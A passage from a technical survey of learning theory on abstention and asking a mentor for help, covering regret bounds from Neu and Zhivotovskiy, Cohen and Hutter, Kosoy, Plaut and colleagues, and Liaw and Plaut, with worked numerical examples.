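Neu and Zhivotovskiy also state a limit half as large, obtained by doubling the learning rate to 2(1 − 2c). Their proof uses the inequality (e^η − 1)/η ≤ 1 + η/2, which is false for every positive η. For example, at the doubled rate with c = 0.1, when 99% of the weight is wrong, the learner's expected loss is 0.982, which exceeds the mix loss of 0.976. The two slope conditions do allow a rate somewhat above 1 − 2c. The best permitted rate is close to 2(1 − 2c) when c is near one half, but only about 1.26 when c is near zero.

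### What a learner loses if it must answer

The table compares the learner with one that cannot abstain and follows an expert drawn with probability proportional to its weight. The table uses c = 0.1 and η = 0.8.

| Share of weight that is wrong | Probability of abstaining | Expected loss with abstention | Mix loss | Expected loss without abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.146 | 0.2 |
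| 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.403 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.726 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without abstention, the expected loss can exceed the mix loss by up to η/8 in every round. Over T rounds, this adds ηT/8 to the regret bound and leads to the standard guarantee that regret is at most √(T ln N / 2), or about 1,858 for 1,000 experts and a million rounds.

No algorithm that has to answer every round can avoid growth of this order. Suppose the labels and the answers of 1,000 experts are all independent, fair coin tosses. Any such algorithm then makes 500,000 mistakes on average in a million rounds. The luckiest expert will have made about 1,620 fewer, and this gap grows as √T.

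A learner that loses 0.49 when it abstains can refer every patient and lose 0.01 less per round than it would by guessing. Over a million rounds, this adds up to 10,000, far more than the luckiest expert gains by chance. The luckiest expert does better than this learner only in shorter runs, and its lead peaks at about 66 after roughly 6,600 rounds. The adversary can then stop tossing coins and let that expert be right in every later round, so the learner can't make up the difference.

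Neu and Zhivotovskiy prove that, for c between 1/4 and 1/2, no learner can guarantee a regret of lower order than the smaller of ln N/(1 − 2c) and √(T ln N). Their proof treats ⊥ as the number 1/2, halfway between the labels 0 and 1. If c = 1/4, the price of abstaining equals the squared error of predicting 1/2. For other prices, the exponent log₂(1/c) replaces 2. Researchers already knew that a loss curved in this way allows constant regret, because hedging between two answers then gives a smaller loss than choosing one at random. At c = 1/2 the exponent is 1, so the loss is linear and hedging loses this advantage.

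The bound limits the learner's total loss but not how often it abstains. In *Logarithmic Regret from Sublinear Hints*, Bhaskara, Kumar and colleagues (2021) studied a related problem in which the learner can pay for help. In each round, the learner may request a hint correlated with the coming losses, then chooses a point in a ball and learns the loss at that point. When losses are random, luck puts the best fixed point ahead of the learner by order √T over T rounds. Each hint gains the learner a fixed amount, so order √T hints are enough to catch up.

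Bhaskara and colleagues turned this observation into an algorithm that works for any sequence of costs. Its regret grows only as log T, and the number of hints it requests grows as √T. If the number of hints grows more slowly than √T, regret of order √T is unavoidable. They apply the result to learning with abstention, where it also limits the number of abstentions.

If the hypothesis class is infinite, ln N is infinite too, so the experts must be counted differently. Over T rounds, a class of Littlestone dimension d can be represented by at most (eT/d)^d experts. The upper bound on regret becomes d ln(eT/d)/(1 − 2c), which grows only logarithmically with T. For d = 20, c = 0.1 and a million rounds, the bound is about 296, compared with about 10,900 for a learner that must always answer.

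### Prices that change over time

Neu and Zhivotovskiy allow the price of a referral, c_t, to differ in each round, as long as it never exceeds one half. The price might vary because a specialist is available in the morning but overwhelmed at night.

The proof handles two kinds of rounds separately. If 1 − 2c_t is at least η, the expected loss is still at most the mix loss. If it is smaller, the expected loss may exceed the mix loss by up to η/8, as it can for a learner that has to answer. With K such expensive rounds, the expected regret is therefore at most

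ln N/η + ηK/8.

Suppose a referral adds a loss of 0.1 in most of a million rounds, but almost 0.5 in 10,000 of them. With 1,000 experts and the best learning rate, the limit on regret is about 186, a tenth of what it would be without abstention.

If prices are instead spread evenly between 0 and one half, some are always too close to one half for the chosen learning rate. A smaller rate makes this happen in fewer rounds, and the limit on regret grows in proportion to the cube root of T, the number of rounds. For 1,000 experts and a million rounds, the limit is about 343.

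The best learning rate depends on the prices, which the hospital may not know in advance. The learner can start with a rate of 1 and lower it as it counts more rounds in which the referral price was too high for the current rate. This increases the limit on regret by only a constant factor. *Exploiting the Surrogate Gap in Online Multiclass Classification* (Van der Hoeven, 2020) reached a similar result by a different proof. Its learner also sets its own rate without knowing the prices, and its regret is at most ln N/(1 − 2c) + (4/3) ln N + 2, where c is now the highest price in the run. With 1,000 experts and a highest price of 0.1, this limit is about 20.

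### Guarantees for a single run

A limit on expected regret doesn't rule out a few very bad runs. Van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi (2022), in *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning*, therefore proved a limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It is of order

(ln N + ln(1/δ))/(1 − 2c).

Reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a million only triples ln(1/δ), from 4.6 to 13.8.

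The proof uses half the learning rate that the earlier argument allows, which keeps the learner's expected loss in each round below the proof's bound by a margin proportional to the probability of abstaining. The loss is random only in rounds where the learner might either abstain or answer, so these margins build up in the same rounds where bad luck can push the loss above its expected value. Over the whole run, the margins are large enough to offset that excess loss.

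*Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions* (Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) gave an earlier result, similar to the one on expected regret, for random data. Its learner studies n labelled examples drawn from one distribution and then outputs a fixed program. Even the best hypothesis in the class may make errors. Without abstention, the program's average loss may exceed that of the best hypothesis by an amount of order √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension. If abstaining counts as a loss of 1/2 − p, the excess falls to the order of d ln(n/d)/(np). With d = 10, n = 1,000,000 and p = 1/4, these bounds are about 0.32% and 0.05%, ignoring constants.

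Their algorithm doesn't randomize. It works in three steps:

1. Using half of the examples, the learner finds the hypothesis with the fewest errors, and all the others that do almost as well.
2. It pairs the winner with each of these in turn. Each pair forms a program that answers when its two hypotheses agree and abstains when they differ.
3. It tests these programs on the other half of the examples and outputs the one with the lowest total loss.

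The slow rate √(d/n) arises when two very different hypotheses look equally good, so choosing between them risks picking the worse one. The paired program avoids this risk by abstaining on the inputs where the two hypotheses differ.

The algorithm treats any abstention price below 1/4 as 1/4. It is therefore the same for a hospital where a mistake is four times as bad as a referral and for one where a mistake is a million times as bad.

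### When a mistake costs a million referrals

The online learner has a similar weakness. To see it, let a referral cost 1 and a mistake cost M, so that c = 1/M. The limit on regret, counted in referrals, is then

M ln N/(1 − 2/M).

Suppose there are 1,000 experts and one of them is always right. The learner's regret then equals its total loss. Enumeration abstains whenever the experts that have never been wrong disagree, and its total loss is at most that of 999 abstentions. The table compares the two guarantees.

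| Cost of a mistake, in referrals | Limit for the weighted vote | Limit for enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86 | 999 |
| 100 | 705 | 999 |
| 1,000 | 6,922 | 999 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 million | 999 |

Enumeration has the better guarantee once M exceeds about 143, or about 180 if the weighted vote uses the best permitted learning rate.

The weakness is in the algorithm as well as the proof. The rule for abstaining depends on the experts' weights, and M affects it only through the learning rate, which rises from 0.8 to almost 1 as M grows from ten to a million. Suppose only the perfect expert calls the first patient urgent. The learner abstains with probability 0.2% and otherwise sends the patient to the waiting room. If the other 999 experts keep making the same mistake, the learner makes about six mistakes on average in the first seven rounds. At M = 1,000,000, the loss from these mistakes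 equals that of about six million referrals. Enumeration would refer the first patient, discard the 999 experts and never abstain again.

The lower bound covers only values of c from 1/4 to 1/2, where a mistake is two to four times as bad as a referral. As mistakes get worse relative to referrals, c approaches zero, so the bound doesn't show that every learner must lose more as M grows.

A more cautious learner can keep its regret independent of M. It runs enumeration, and if all the surviving experts are wrong together, it starts again with the full set. The learner makes one mistake before each restart, but every expert has also made at least one since the previous restart. So if the best expert makes L mistakes, the learner makes at most L and abstains at most (L + 1)(N − 1) times. With 1,000 experts and L = 10, its total loss exceeds the best expert's by at most the loss from 10,989 abstentions,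 however large the loss from a mistake.

This learner may still make ten mistakes. At M = 1,000,000, they count as much as ten million referrals, while referring all one million patients to a doctor would have counted as only one million. Low regret does not prevent this, because the best expert itself does worse than a program that never answers.

### Experts that may abstain

A better standard of comparison would be an expert that can also abstain. In *Online Learning with Abstentions*, Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017) studied experts that each have one rule for answering and another for deciding when to abstain. In their setting, the learner doesn't see the label when it abstains. One of their examples is a doctor who orders more laboratory tests instead of making a diagnosis.

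The learner sees every expert's loss when it answers, but when it abstains it knows only the losses of the experts that also abstained, which are all c. Its record of the other experts therefore has gaps that depend on its own choices. To correct for this, the algorithm divides each loss it sees by the probability that it would see it. Rarely observed losses then count for more, and each expert's estimated total loss is right on average.

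Cortes and colleagues prove that the regret is at most √(2(c² + 1)T ln N). For N = 1,000 experts, T = 1,000,000 rounds and c = 0.1, this bound is about 3,735, and it grows as √T.

No learner can avoid growth of this order when experts can abstain, even if it always sees the label. Suppose one expert always abstains, another always answers "not urgent", and each patient has a 10% chance of being urgent. With c = 0.1, any learner's average loss is at least 0.1 per patient. After a million patients, the luckier expert's total loss will be lower than the learner's by at least about 120 on average, and this gap grows as √T. In Neu and Zhivotovskiy's model, the learner could make up for such luck because it could abstain and the experts could not.

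The limit again grows with M. If a mistake is as bad as a million referrals, the limit is about 3.7 billion referrals over a million rounds. *Bandits with Abstention under Expert Advice* (2024) considers learners that choose among several actions and see only the reward for the one they took. Abstaining always gives a reward of zero, and every other reward lies between −1 and 1, so this model also has a maximum loss per round.

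Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, count mistakes and abstentions separately, so they don't need to set a price for abstaining. They compare the learner with the expert that abstains least among those that make no mistakes. Such an expert always exists because they include one that always abstains. The learner sees the label only when it abstains. This would suit a small device that can either classify a recording itself or send it to a powerful model on a server.

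Their algorithm keeps every expert that it hasn't seen make a mistake:

1. If all the remaining experts give the same response, whether an answer or ⊥, the learner does the same.
2. If they differ, it abstains with a small probability p and uses the label to discard every expert whose answer was wrong.
3. Otherwise it gives any answer that one of them suggests.

An expert makes about 1/p mistakes on average before the learner catches one. With N experts, the learner therefore makes at most about N/p mistakes on average and abstains at most pT more times than the best error-free expert. With ten experts, a million rounds and p = 0.0032, both limits are about 3,200. For any μ above 0 and up to 1, the learner can keep mistakes to the order of T^μ and extra abstentions to the order of T^(1−μ), ignoring logarithmic factors. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on these exponents.

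Suppose, for example, that one expert always abstains and another always answers "not urgent". If no patient is urgent, the second expert makes no mistakes, and every referral is an extra one. Consider a learner that would refer at most 1,000 of a million patients in that case. If one patient in 1,000 is urgent instead, there is a 37% chance that none of those referrals reveals an urgent case. The learner would then send about 1,000 urgent patients to the waiting room with no feedback showing the mistakes, so its expected number of mistakes is at least about 367.

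More referrals reduce this number but don't bring it to zero. If one patient in 500,000 is urgent and the learner refers every second patient out of a million, there is still a 37% chance that none of its referrals is urgent. On average, one of the patients it doesn't refer is urgent, so the expected number of mistakes is at least 0.37. If the cost of a mistake has no maximum, the learner's expected loss has no maximum either.

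## Can asking a mentor keep the total risk of catastrophe small?

In the experts model, a mistake adds to the learner's loss but doesn't change which patients arrive next. Other mistakes affect everything that follows. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). An agent must first choose between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which from what it has seen.

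No algorithm can solve this problem without help. Suppose each round brings a reward of 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, and consider two worlds that differ only in which of two actions leads to Heaven and which leads to Hell. An agent that takes the first action with probability p goes to Hell with probability p in one world and 1 − p in the other. At least one of these probabilities is one half or more, so in that world the agent's expected regret over a million rounds is at least about 500,000.

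Most of the theory avoids the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable. Some models return the agent to its starting point at regular intervals. Others judge the agent only by how well it acts in the states it has reached, as the guarantee for R-max does, so an agent trapped in a bad state counts as successful if it acts as well as it can there. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that algorithms designed for such models eventually enter every trap they encounter.

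If errors may be permanent, the agent needs either prior knowledge or outside help. A mentor can help by acting in the agent's place while the agent watches, so asking the mentor is a form of abstention.

### A pessimist that defers to its mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that plans for the worst case. It starts with a list of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the history so far, and a list of policies that the mentor might be following. The agent gives each item on both lists a prior probability, which it updates by Bayes' rule. In each round it does the following:

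1. It takes the most probable world-models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a share β.
2. It finds the policy whose worst expected reward across these models is highest.
3. It draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world.
4. If the result beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero, it lets the mentor act. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

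In the Heaven or Hell problem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps a model in which the first action leads to Hell and another in which the second does. Both actions have a worst-case value of zero, so the mentor chooses.

The main safety result covers any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. With high probability, the agent never causes E for the first time, although the mentor may. The designer doesn't have to describe E to the agent or even think of it. The proof uses a world-model called μ_E, which matches the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever:

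1. As long as E hasn't happened, μ_E predicts exactly as well as the true model. Observations therefore never change the ratio of their probabilities.
2. The true model's probability is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value, so the same holds for μ_E. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E stays among the models that the agent considers.
3. Any action that causes E then has a worst case of zero. The agent either finds a better action or defers to the mentor.

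The probability that the agent ever causes E first is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior probability of μ_E. If w is one in 100,000, guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% requires a β of at least 0.9999999. This limit covers the agent's whole lifetime and doesn't depend on how bad E is. But the limit is never zero, so it doesn't cap the expected harm if the harm from E has no maximum.

The guarantee holds only if the prior gives positive probability to the true world, to the mentor's actual policy and to μ_E for every catastrophe the designer wants to avoid. Cohen and Hutter achieve this by including every world-model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. The guarantee then covers every event that a program can recognize within slightly tighter limits. However, computing the probabilities for so many models is generally infeasible. Designers also can't calculate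 w for a catastrophe that nobody has thought of, so they can't tell whether β is high enough.

The same argument applies to harmless and beneficial events. A very pessimistic agent treats the first use of a new medicine like the first use of a poison, and leaves both to the mentor. Even so, Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time. Both guarantees hold only in the limit, so they don't show how long the agent will need its mentor.

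### Acting only where the mentor might

Kosoy obtained explicit rates for a simpler setting with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both the world and the mentor. The mentor must be *ε-sane*, meaning it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and, in every state, takes an optimal action with probability greater than ε.

The learner periodically draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and follows the policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis it still holds gives the mentor some chance of taking that action in the current state. If so, and if the true hypothesis is among them, the action is safe, because a sane mentor never enters a trap. Otherwise, the learner lets the mentor choose the action.

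In the Heaven or Hell problem, the learner needs to delegate to the mentor only once. The learner holds two hypotheses, and under each, the mentor would never take the action that leads to Hell. Whichever action the mentor takes rules out one hypothesis.

In general, each delegation gives the learner some minimum expected amount of information about which hypothesis is true. The learner starts with N equally likely hypotheses and drops any whose probability falls below a threshold η. The expected number of delegations is then at most of order ln N/(ηε), if ε is small compared with one over the number of actions.

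Dropping hypotheses is risky because the learner may drop the true one, with probability at most η(N − 1), and then enter a trap. With N = 10 and η = 0.001, this probability is at most 0.9%, and the limit on delegations for ε = 0.1 is of order 23,000. Setting η to zero would remove the risk, but also the limit on delegations.

Kosoy's learner discounts future rewards by a factor γ per round, so roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds matter. With the best choice of η, its regret as a fraction of the largest possible reward is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and it delegates on the order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4) times. If a million rounds matter, these are about 0.03 and 32. But the regret bound also contains a factor of N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses this factor is about 32, which raises the bound to about 1, the largest possible regret, so the bound is informative only over much longer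 periods.

Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, so the learner can perform far better than its mentor. A mentor who takes the best action only one time in ten is good enough, as long as the other nine actions are safe.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut and colleagues (2024) don't use a prior. In each round, the learner sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who then demonstrates an action. The payoff of an action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, assuming none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. The learner never sees the payoffs, because in reality nobody observes the probability of a disaster that didn't happen. It learns only from the mentor's actions.

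Regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues require that this difference go to zero as the number of rounds T grows. A low average risk per round would not be enough, because if every action adds a risk of one in 1,000, the chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is about 0.005%.

Because payoffs are probabilities, this model doesn't need to assume a limit on how bad a catastrophe can be. It also treats all catastrophes as equally bad, so the designer can reduce the chance of a catastrophe but can't give priority to preventing the worst ones.

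The guarantee keeps the total risk of catastrophe small only if the mentor's own risk is small. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and regret is at most 1%, the learner's chance may be as high as 6%. If the mentor is almost certain to cause one, low regret puts no useful limit on the learner's risk.

To decide when to ask, the learner compares inputs. Each input is a list of n numbers, and the learner may use what the mentor did for one input when it meets a similar one. The assumption that makes this reasonable is *local generalization*. Let μ(x, y) be the payoff of action y for input x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action. Then there must be a constant L such that, for all inputs x and x′,

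|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. Suppose the mentor's cutoff for urgent patients is 0.4, and the learner sends a patient with a score of 0.41 to the waiting room because the mentor did so for a score of 0.39. This is a mistake, but with L = 1 it adds at most 0.02 to the risk of catastrophe.

For the assumption to hold, inputs that need very different responses must be far apart. The 2025 paper gives the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at a diameter of 3 mm, a spot of 3.1 mm would need a very different response from one of 3 mm. The assumption could then fail if the input recorded only size, but another encoding of the images could put the two spots far apart. The learner doesn't have to know the encoding or L, but it must be able to measure how far a new input is from earlier ones.

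### Why a mentor and similarity are not enough

Without local generalization, a single mistake could be fatal however similar the inputs, and the earlier result about an alarm that nobody could foresee would apply. But even with local generalization, Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner can be almost certain to fail. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, worst-case regret approaches 1, although the mentor is perfectly safe. This is true even when inputs are spread evenly over the range from 0 to 1. The proof divides that range into small, unrelated problems:

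1. Divide the range into f equal sections, and toss a coin in each to decide which of two actions is right there.
2. Make the right action completely safe. Make the wrong one safe at the edges of the section and steadily riskier towards the middle, where the risk reaches L/(2f). This is as much as local generalization allows.
3. The mentor's answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. A learner that asks at most g questions has to guess in at least f − g sections, where it is wrong about half the time.
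4. A wrong action adds a risk of L/(4f) on average. If f is much larger than g, the added risks therefore sum to about LT/(8f) over T rounds.

Choosing f = √(gT) makes this sum grow without limit. With L = 1, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, there are about 31,600 sections and the sum is about 3.8, so the learner's chance of survival is about e^(−3.8), or 2%. With a trillion rounds and a million questions, the sum is about 125, and survival is practically impossible.

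The number of sections must be between g and T. With fewer than g sections, the learner could ask about each one. With T sections, each mistake would add so little risk that even a learner that was always wrong would have about a 78% chance of surviving.

### Few mistakes, each of limited cost

The proof relies on a mentor whose policy can switch between actions any number of times. Plaut and colleagues rule out such mentors by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of finite Littlestone dimension. Finite VC dimension is also enough if inputs are smoothed, so that the adversary can't concentrate them on a small region.

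Their algorithm combines Hedge, the method of weighted experts described earlier, with a check for unfamiliar inputs. It first replaces the class with a finite set of policies that approximates it well. A parameter ε sets how cautious the learner is, and each round then goes as follows:

1. With probability 1/√(εT), the learner asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
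2. Otherwise it draws a policy at random in proportion to the weights, and sees which action this policy proposes.
3. It looks for the nearest stored input for which the mentor took that same action.
4. If the distance is more than ε^(1/n), it asks the mentor and stores the input with the mentor's action. If the distance is smaller, it takes the proposed action.

The analysis multiplies a small number of mistakes by a small cost per mistake:

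1. Hedge limits the number of mistakes. Apart from logarithms and constants, the drawn policies disagree with the mentor about εT times.
2. The check limits the cost. Whenever the learner acts, the mentor has taken the same action for an input at most ε^(1/n) away, so a mistake adds at most Lε^(1/n) to the risk.
3. The drop in the product of the payoffs is never larger than the sum of the drops in the individual rounds. Regret is therefore at most about εT × Lε^(1/n).
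4. With ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)), the learner makes about T^(1/(2n+1)) mistakes, each adding at most L·T^(−2/(2n+1)). Regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)).

The number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Most are the random ones in step 1 of the algorithm. The check for unfamiliar inputs adds a limited number, because each of its questions either reveals a wrong proposal, which Hedge seldom makes, or adds a stored point far from all earlier ones with the same action. Only about 1/ε such points fit into a region of fixed size.

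The table shows these rates for a million rounds and L = 1, without constants and logarithms.

| Numbers per input (n) | Mistakes | Added risk per mistake | Total added risk | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 251,000 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 534,000 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

With n = 10 numbers per input, the learner asks in 72% of rounds and may still add about one half to the risk of catastrophe. Both figures improve with longer runs, but extremely slowly when n is large.

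For a class of Littlestone dimension 1 and n = 1, including the factors left out of the table raises the proof's limit on mistakes in a million rounds from 100 to about 2,960, so the limit on added risk is 30%. That limit falls to 1% after about 150 billion rounds.

A longer run is safer, even though risk accumulates as a run goes on, because the learner sets ε at the start according to the planned length. In a longer run, it asks more questions in total and requires closer matches before it acts.

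### Wrong in 98% of rounds

The previous algorithm has no guarantee for thresholds on the real numbers if an adversary chooses the inputs, because this class has infinite Littlestone dimension. Plaut and colleagues found a different learner for this case that keeps the total risk small. It works with intervals:

1. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into g equal intervals.
2. When an input falls in an interval where it has never asked, it asks the mentor. From then on, it repeats the mentor's action for every input in that interval.
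3. After T/g rounds in the same interval, it splits the interval in half and treats each half in the same way.

For thresholds, this learner asks at most 5g questions and adds a risk of at most 4LT/g². With T = 1,000,000 rounds, L = 1 and g = 20,000, it asks at most 100,000 questions and adds a risk of at most 1%.

The learner can still make a very large number of mistakes. Suppose the adversary sends an input just below the cutoff, and the learner asks the mentor. The adversary then sends 49 inputs from just above the cutoff in the same interval, and each time the learner repeats the mentor's answer, which is wrong there. When the interval splits, the adversary does the same in the half that contains the cutoff. The learner is wrong in about 98% of the rounds. But the intervals keep halving, so the mistakes soon happen so close to the cutoff that they add almost no risk.

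Unlike a KWIK learner, the learner here doesn't need to be right if the mentor's action for a very similar input is nearly as safe as the right one.

The guarantee therefore depends on L, which limits how quickly danger can grow with distance. If L is 100 instead of 1, the limit on added risk in the same run rises to 100%, which guarantees nothing. Bringing it back to 1% would take ten times as many intervals and raise the limit on questions to a million, one for every round. With a billion rounds, about 32 million questions would be enough, or 3% of the rounds. The learner runs the same way whatever L is, but a designer who can't name an upper limit for L doesn't know how much risk remains.

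Plaut and colleagues leave open whether similar guarantees are possible for every class of finite VC dimension when an adversary chooses the inputs freely.

### Steps that cannot be undone

Avoiding catastrophe is rarely an agent's only purpose, and its actions usually affect which situations it faces next. The 2025 paper extends the approach to Markov decision processes in which some states may be impossible to leave. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when each starts from the same state and acts for T rounds. An agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven therefore has a regret of T − 1.

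Plaut and colleagues reach this setting through three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one:

1. *From constant feedback to occasional questions.* Take a learner that sees the mentor's action after every round, and let it ask in only k randomly chosen rounds on average. An error can then persist until the next question, so the limit on mistakes grows by a factor of about T/k. Littlestone's optimal algorithm makes at most d mistakes with constant feedback, where d is the Littlestone dimension, and at most dT/k on average with k questions.
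2. *From few mistakes to little risk.* Add the check for unfamiliar inputs, so that the learner also asks whenever the nearest matching input is more than a distance ε away. Each mistake then adds a risk of at most Lε, and the total is at most LεdT/k.
3. *From little risk to high reward.* An agent with this guarantee also does well in a Markov decision process, without any change to the algorithm. Its regret is at most T + 1 times the limit on total risk.

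The third reduction requires local generalization for the transitions between states. If the agent copies the mentor's action from a nearby state, the probabilities of the possible next states must be almost the same as if the mentor had acted. Each mistake then has only a small chance of taking the agent off the course it would have followed under the mentor. If that happens, the agent can lose at most 1 in each remaining round, which explains the factor of about T. The agent also loses a little reward through the mistaken actions themselves, which Plaut and colleagues bound separately.

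Both the regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With n = 1, d = 1, L = 1 and a million rounds, the agent asks about 31,600 random questions, plus a few thousand about unfamiliar states. It makes at most about 32 mistakes on average, each with at most a 0.1% chance of changing its course. Its total reward is at most about 32,000 lower than the mentor's, out of a possible million. With ten numbers per state (n = 10), the formula gives about 534,000 for both regret and questions, which is again little better than asking every round.

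Unlike Kosoy's result, this one covers infinitely many states, so an agent can't succeed by eventually asking about every state. It also allows for a mentor who might enter a trap, but it guarantees only that the agent will do almost as well as that mentor.

The rewards must still lie between 0 and 1, so the agent can lose at most one unit of reward per round, even in Hell. If Hell could be arbitrarily bad, the agent in the example would still have at most about a 3% chance of leaving the mentor's course, but its expected loss would have no limit.

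## What can be guaranteed when losses are unbounded and nobody answers?

A mentor may be unavailable, or there may be too many deployed systems for each to have one. Liaw and Plaut ask what a learner can achieve alone if it can always choose to do nothing. Their learner finds out nothing when it abstains, and a single wrong action can cause an unbounded loss, so it can't safely learn from its mistakes the way the classifiers with hidden labels did.

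### Commit or abstain

Suppose a program can run a chemical plant. It works well under normal conditions, but nobody knows how it behaves under unusual ones. In each round, the learner sees the current conditions as a list x of n numbers, which measure how far the plant is from normal operation. It then has two options:

- *Abstain.* The plant stands idle, the reward is exactly 0, and the learner doesn't find out how the program would have done.
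- *Commit.* The program runs, and the learner observes the reward r(x) with some random noise. The reward is never more than 1 but can be arbitrarily negative.

Rewards have an upper bound but no lower bound because a single action can cause a catastrophe but rarely brings an enormous benefit. Regret measures how far the learner's choice in each round falls short of the better option for that input, whether committing or abstaining. Abstaining therefore adds at most 1 to regret per round, while committing can add any amount.

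As the Heaven or Hell problem showed, no learner can succeed without some further assumption. Liaw and Plaut make three:

1. The reward for committing changes at a bounded rate. For some constant L, |r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.
2. Committing pays at one known point, the origin, so r(0) > 0.
3. The inputs are independent draws from one distribution, which the learner doesn't know.

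The first two assumptions together limit the loss from committing on any particular input. If the input is at a distance of 50 from the origin, committing can lose at most 50L. Losses are unbounded only because inputs can be arbitrarily far from the origin.

### One careless commitment

The first impossibility result concerns learners that ignore this distance. Let r(x) = 1 − L‖x‖, and suppose the inputs have such heavy tails that their average distance from the origin, E‖x‖, is infinite. A learner that always commits in the first round then has an expected reward of 1 − L·E‖x‖ = −∞ in that round, while abstaining would have given 0. Regret is never negative in any later round, so the expected regret of the whole run is infinite.

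The Cauchy distribution has tails of this kind. Half of its values lie within 1 of the centre, and only about 6% lie beyond 10. Values up to a distance of a million contribute just 8.8 to the average distance, but each further tenfold increase in distance adds another 1.5, so the average is infinite.

Waiting a fixed number of rounds before the first commitment doesn't help, nor does committing with a fixed probability below 1. Many standard algorithms for *bandit* problems, in which the learner sees only the reward for the action it took, start by trying every action once.

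Some bandit algorithms allow "unbounded losses" in a weaker sense. *Improved Algorithms for Adversarial Bandits with Unbounded Losses* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) gives algorithms that don't need to know the largest loss in advance. For non-negative losses and n actions, the regret bound is of order √n times the square root of the sum, over all rounds, of each round's largest loss squared, ignoring logarithms. If a single loss in a million rounds is a billion, the bound exceeds a billion. The algorithms adjust to the size of the losses only after incurring them.

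### When every input is far away

A learner that takes distance into account can still fail. Suppose every input in a run of T rounds lies at distance T from the origin, and consider two possible worlds. In the good world, committing always has a reward of 1. In the bad world, the reward is 1 − L‖x‖, which is 1 − LT for every input that arrives.

1. Until the learner first commits, it sees the same things in both worlds. The probability p that it ever commits is therefore the same in both.
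2. In the bad world, the first commitment loses LT − 1, so expected regret is at least p(LT − 1).
3. In the good world, a learner that never commits misses a reward of 1 in every round, so expected regret is at least (1 − p)T.
4. If p is at least one half, the first of these is at least (LT − 1)/2. Otherwise the second is more than T/2. In one of the two worlds, regret therefore grows in proportion to T.

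With L = 1 and a million rounds, no learner can guarantee an expected regret below about 500,000. With L = 100, this lower bound rises to about 990,000, so the learner can hardly do better than abstain every time.

The distance has to grow with T for this proof to work. If every input were at a distance of 50, a learner would lose at most 50L on one trial, and it could tolerate that loss in a long enough run.

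### The algorithm

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm learns only where a bad outcome would be affordable. It needs to know T, L and the size of the noise σ. Before the first round, it divides the input space into cubes with sides of length w = T^(−1/(n+2)). It then marks as trusted every cube that touches a ball of radius ln T around the origin. Each round goes as follows:

1. If the input lies outside the trusted cubes, the learner abstains.
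2. If the input lies in a trusted cube, the learner takes the average reward it has observed in that cube and adds two allowances. One covers the uncertainty of the average and shrinks as 1/√k after k commitments. The other, L√n·w, covers the variation of the reward within the cube.
3. If the total is below zero, the learner abstains. It receives no new rewards from that cube, so it will abstain there for the rest of the run.
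4. Otherwise it commits and updates the average.

If each input is a single number and there are a million rounds, the trusted region extends 13.8 on either side of the origin and contains about 2,760 intervals of width 0.01.

The rule in step 3 is the reverse of the KWIK rule, because the learner commits unless it has evidence that committing is harmful. It therefore commits in any cube it has never tried. Suppose L = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the observed averages equal the true ones. With the usual constant in the first allowance, the learner commits 115 times before it stops in an interval where the average reward is −1, and twice where the average is −10.

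### How much regret remains

The bound on regret comes from adding up the possible losses:

1. With probability at least 1 − 1/T, every observed average stays within its allowance. If one doesn't, the learner might commit to harmful inputs throughout the run. But each commitment can lose only about L ln T, so this possibility adds at most about 1 + L ln T to the expected regret.
2. In a cube where the average reward is −a, clearly below zero, the learner stops after a number of commitments of order σ² ln T/a². Each loses about a, so a slightly harmful cube can do more damage in total than a very harmful one.
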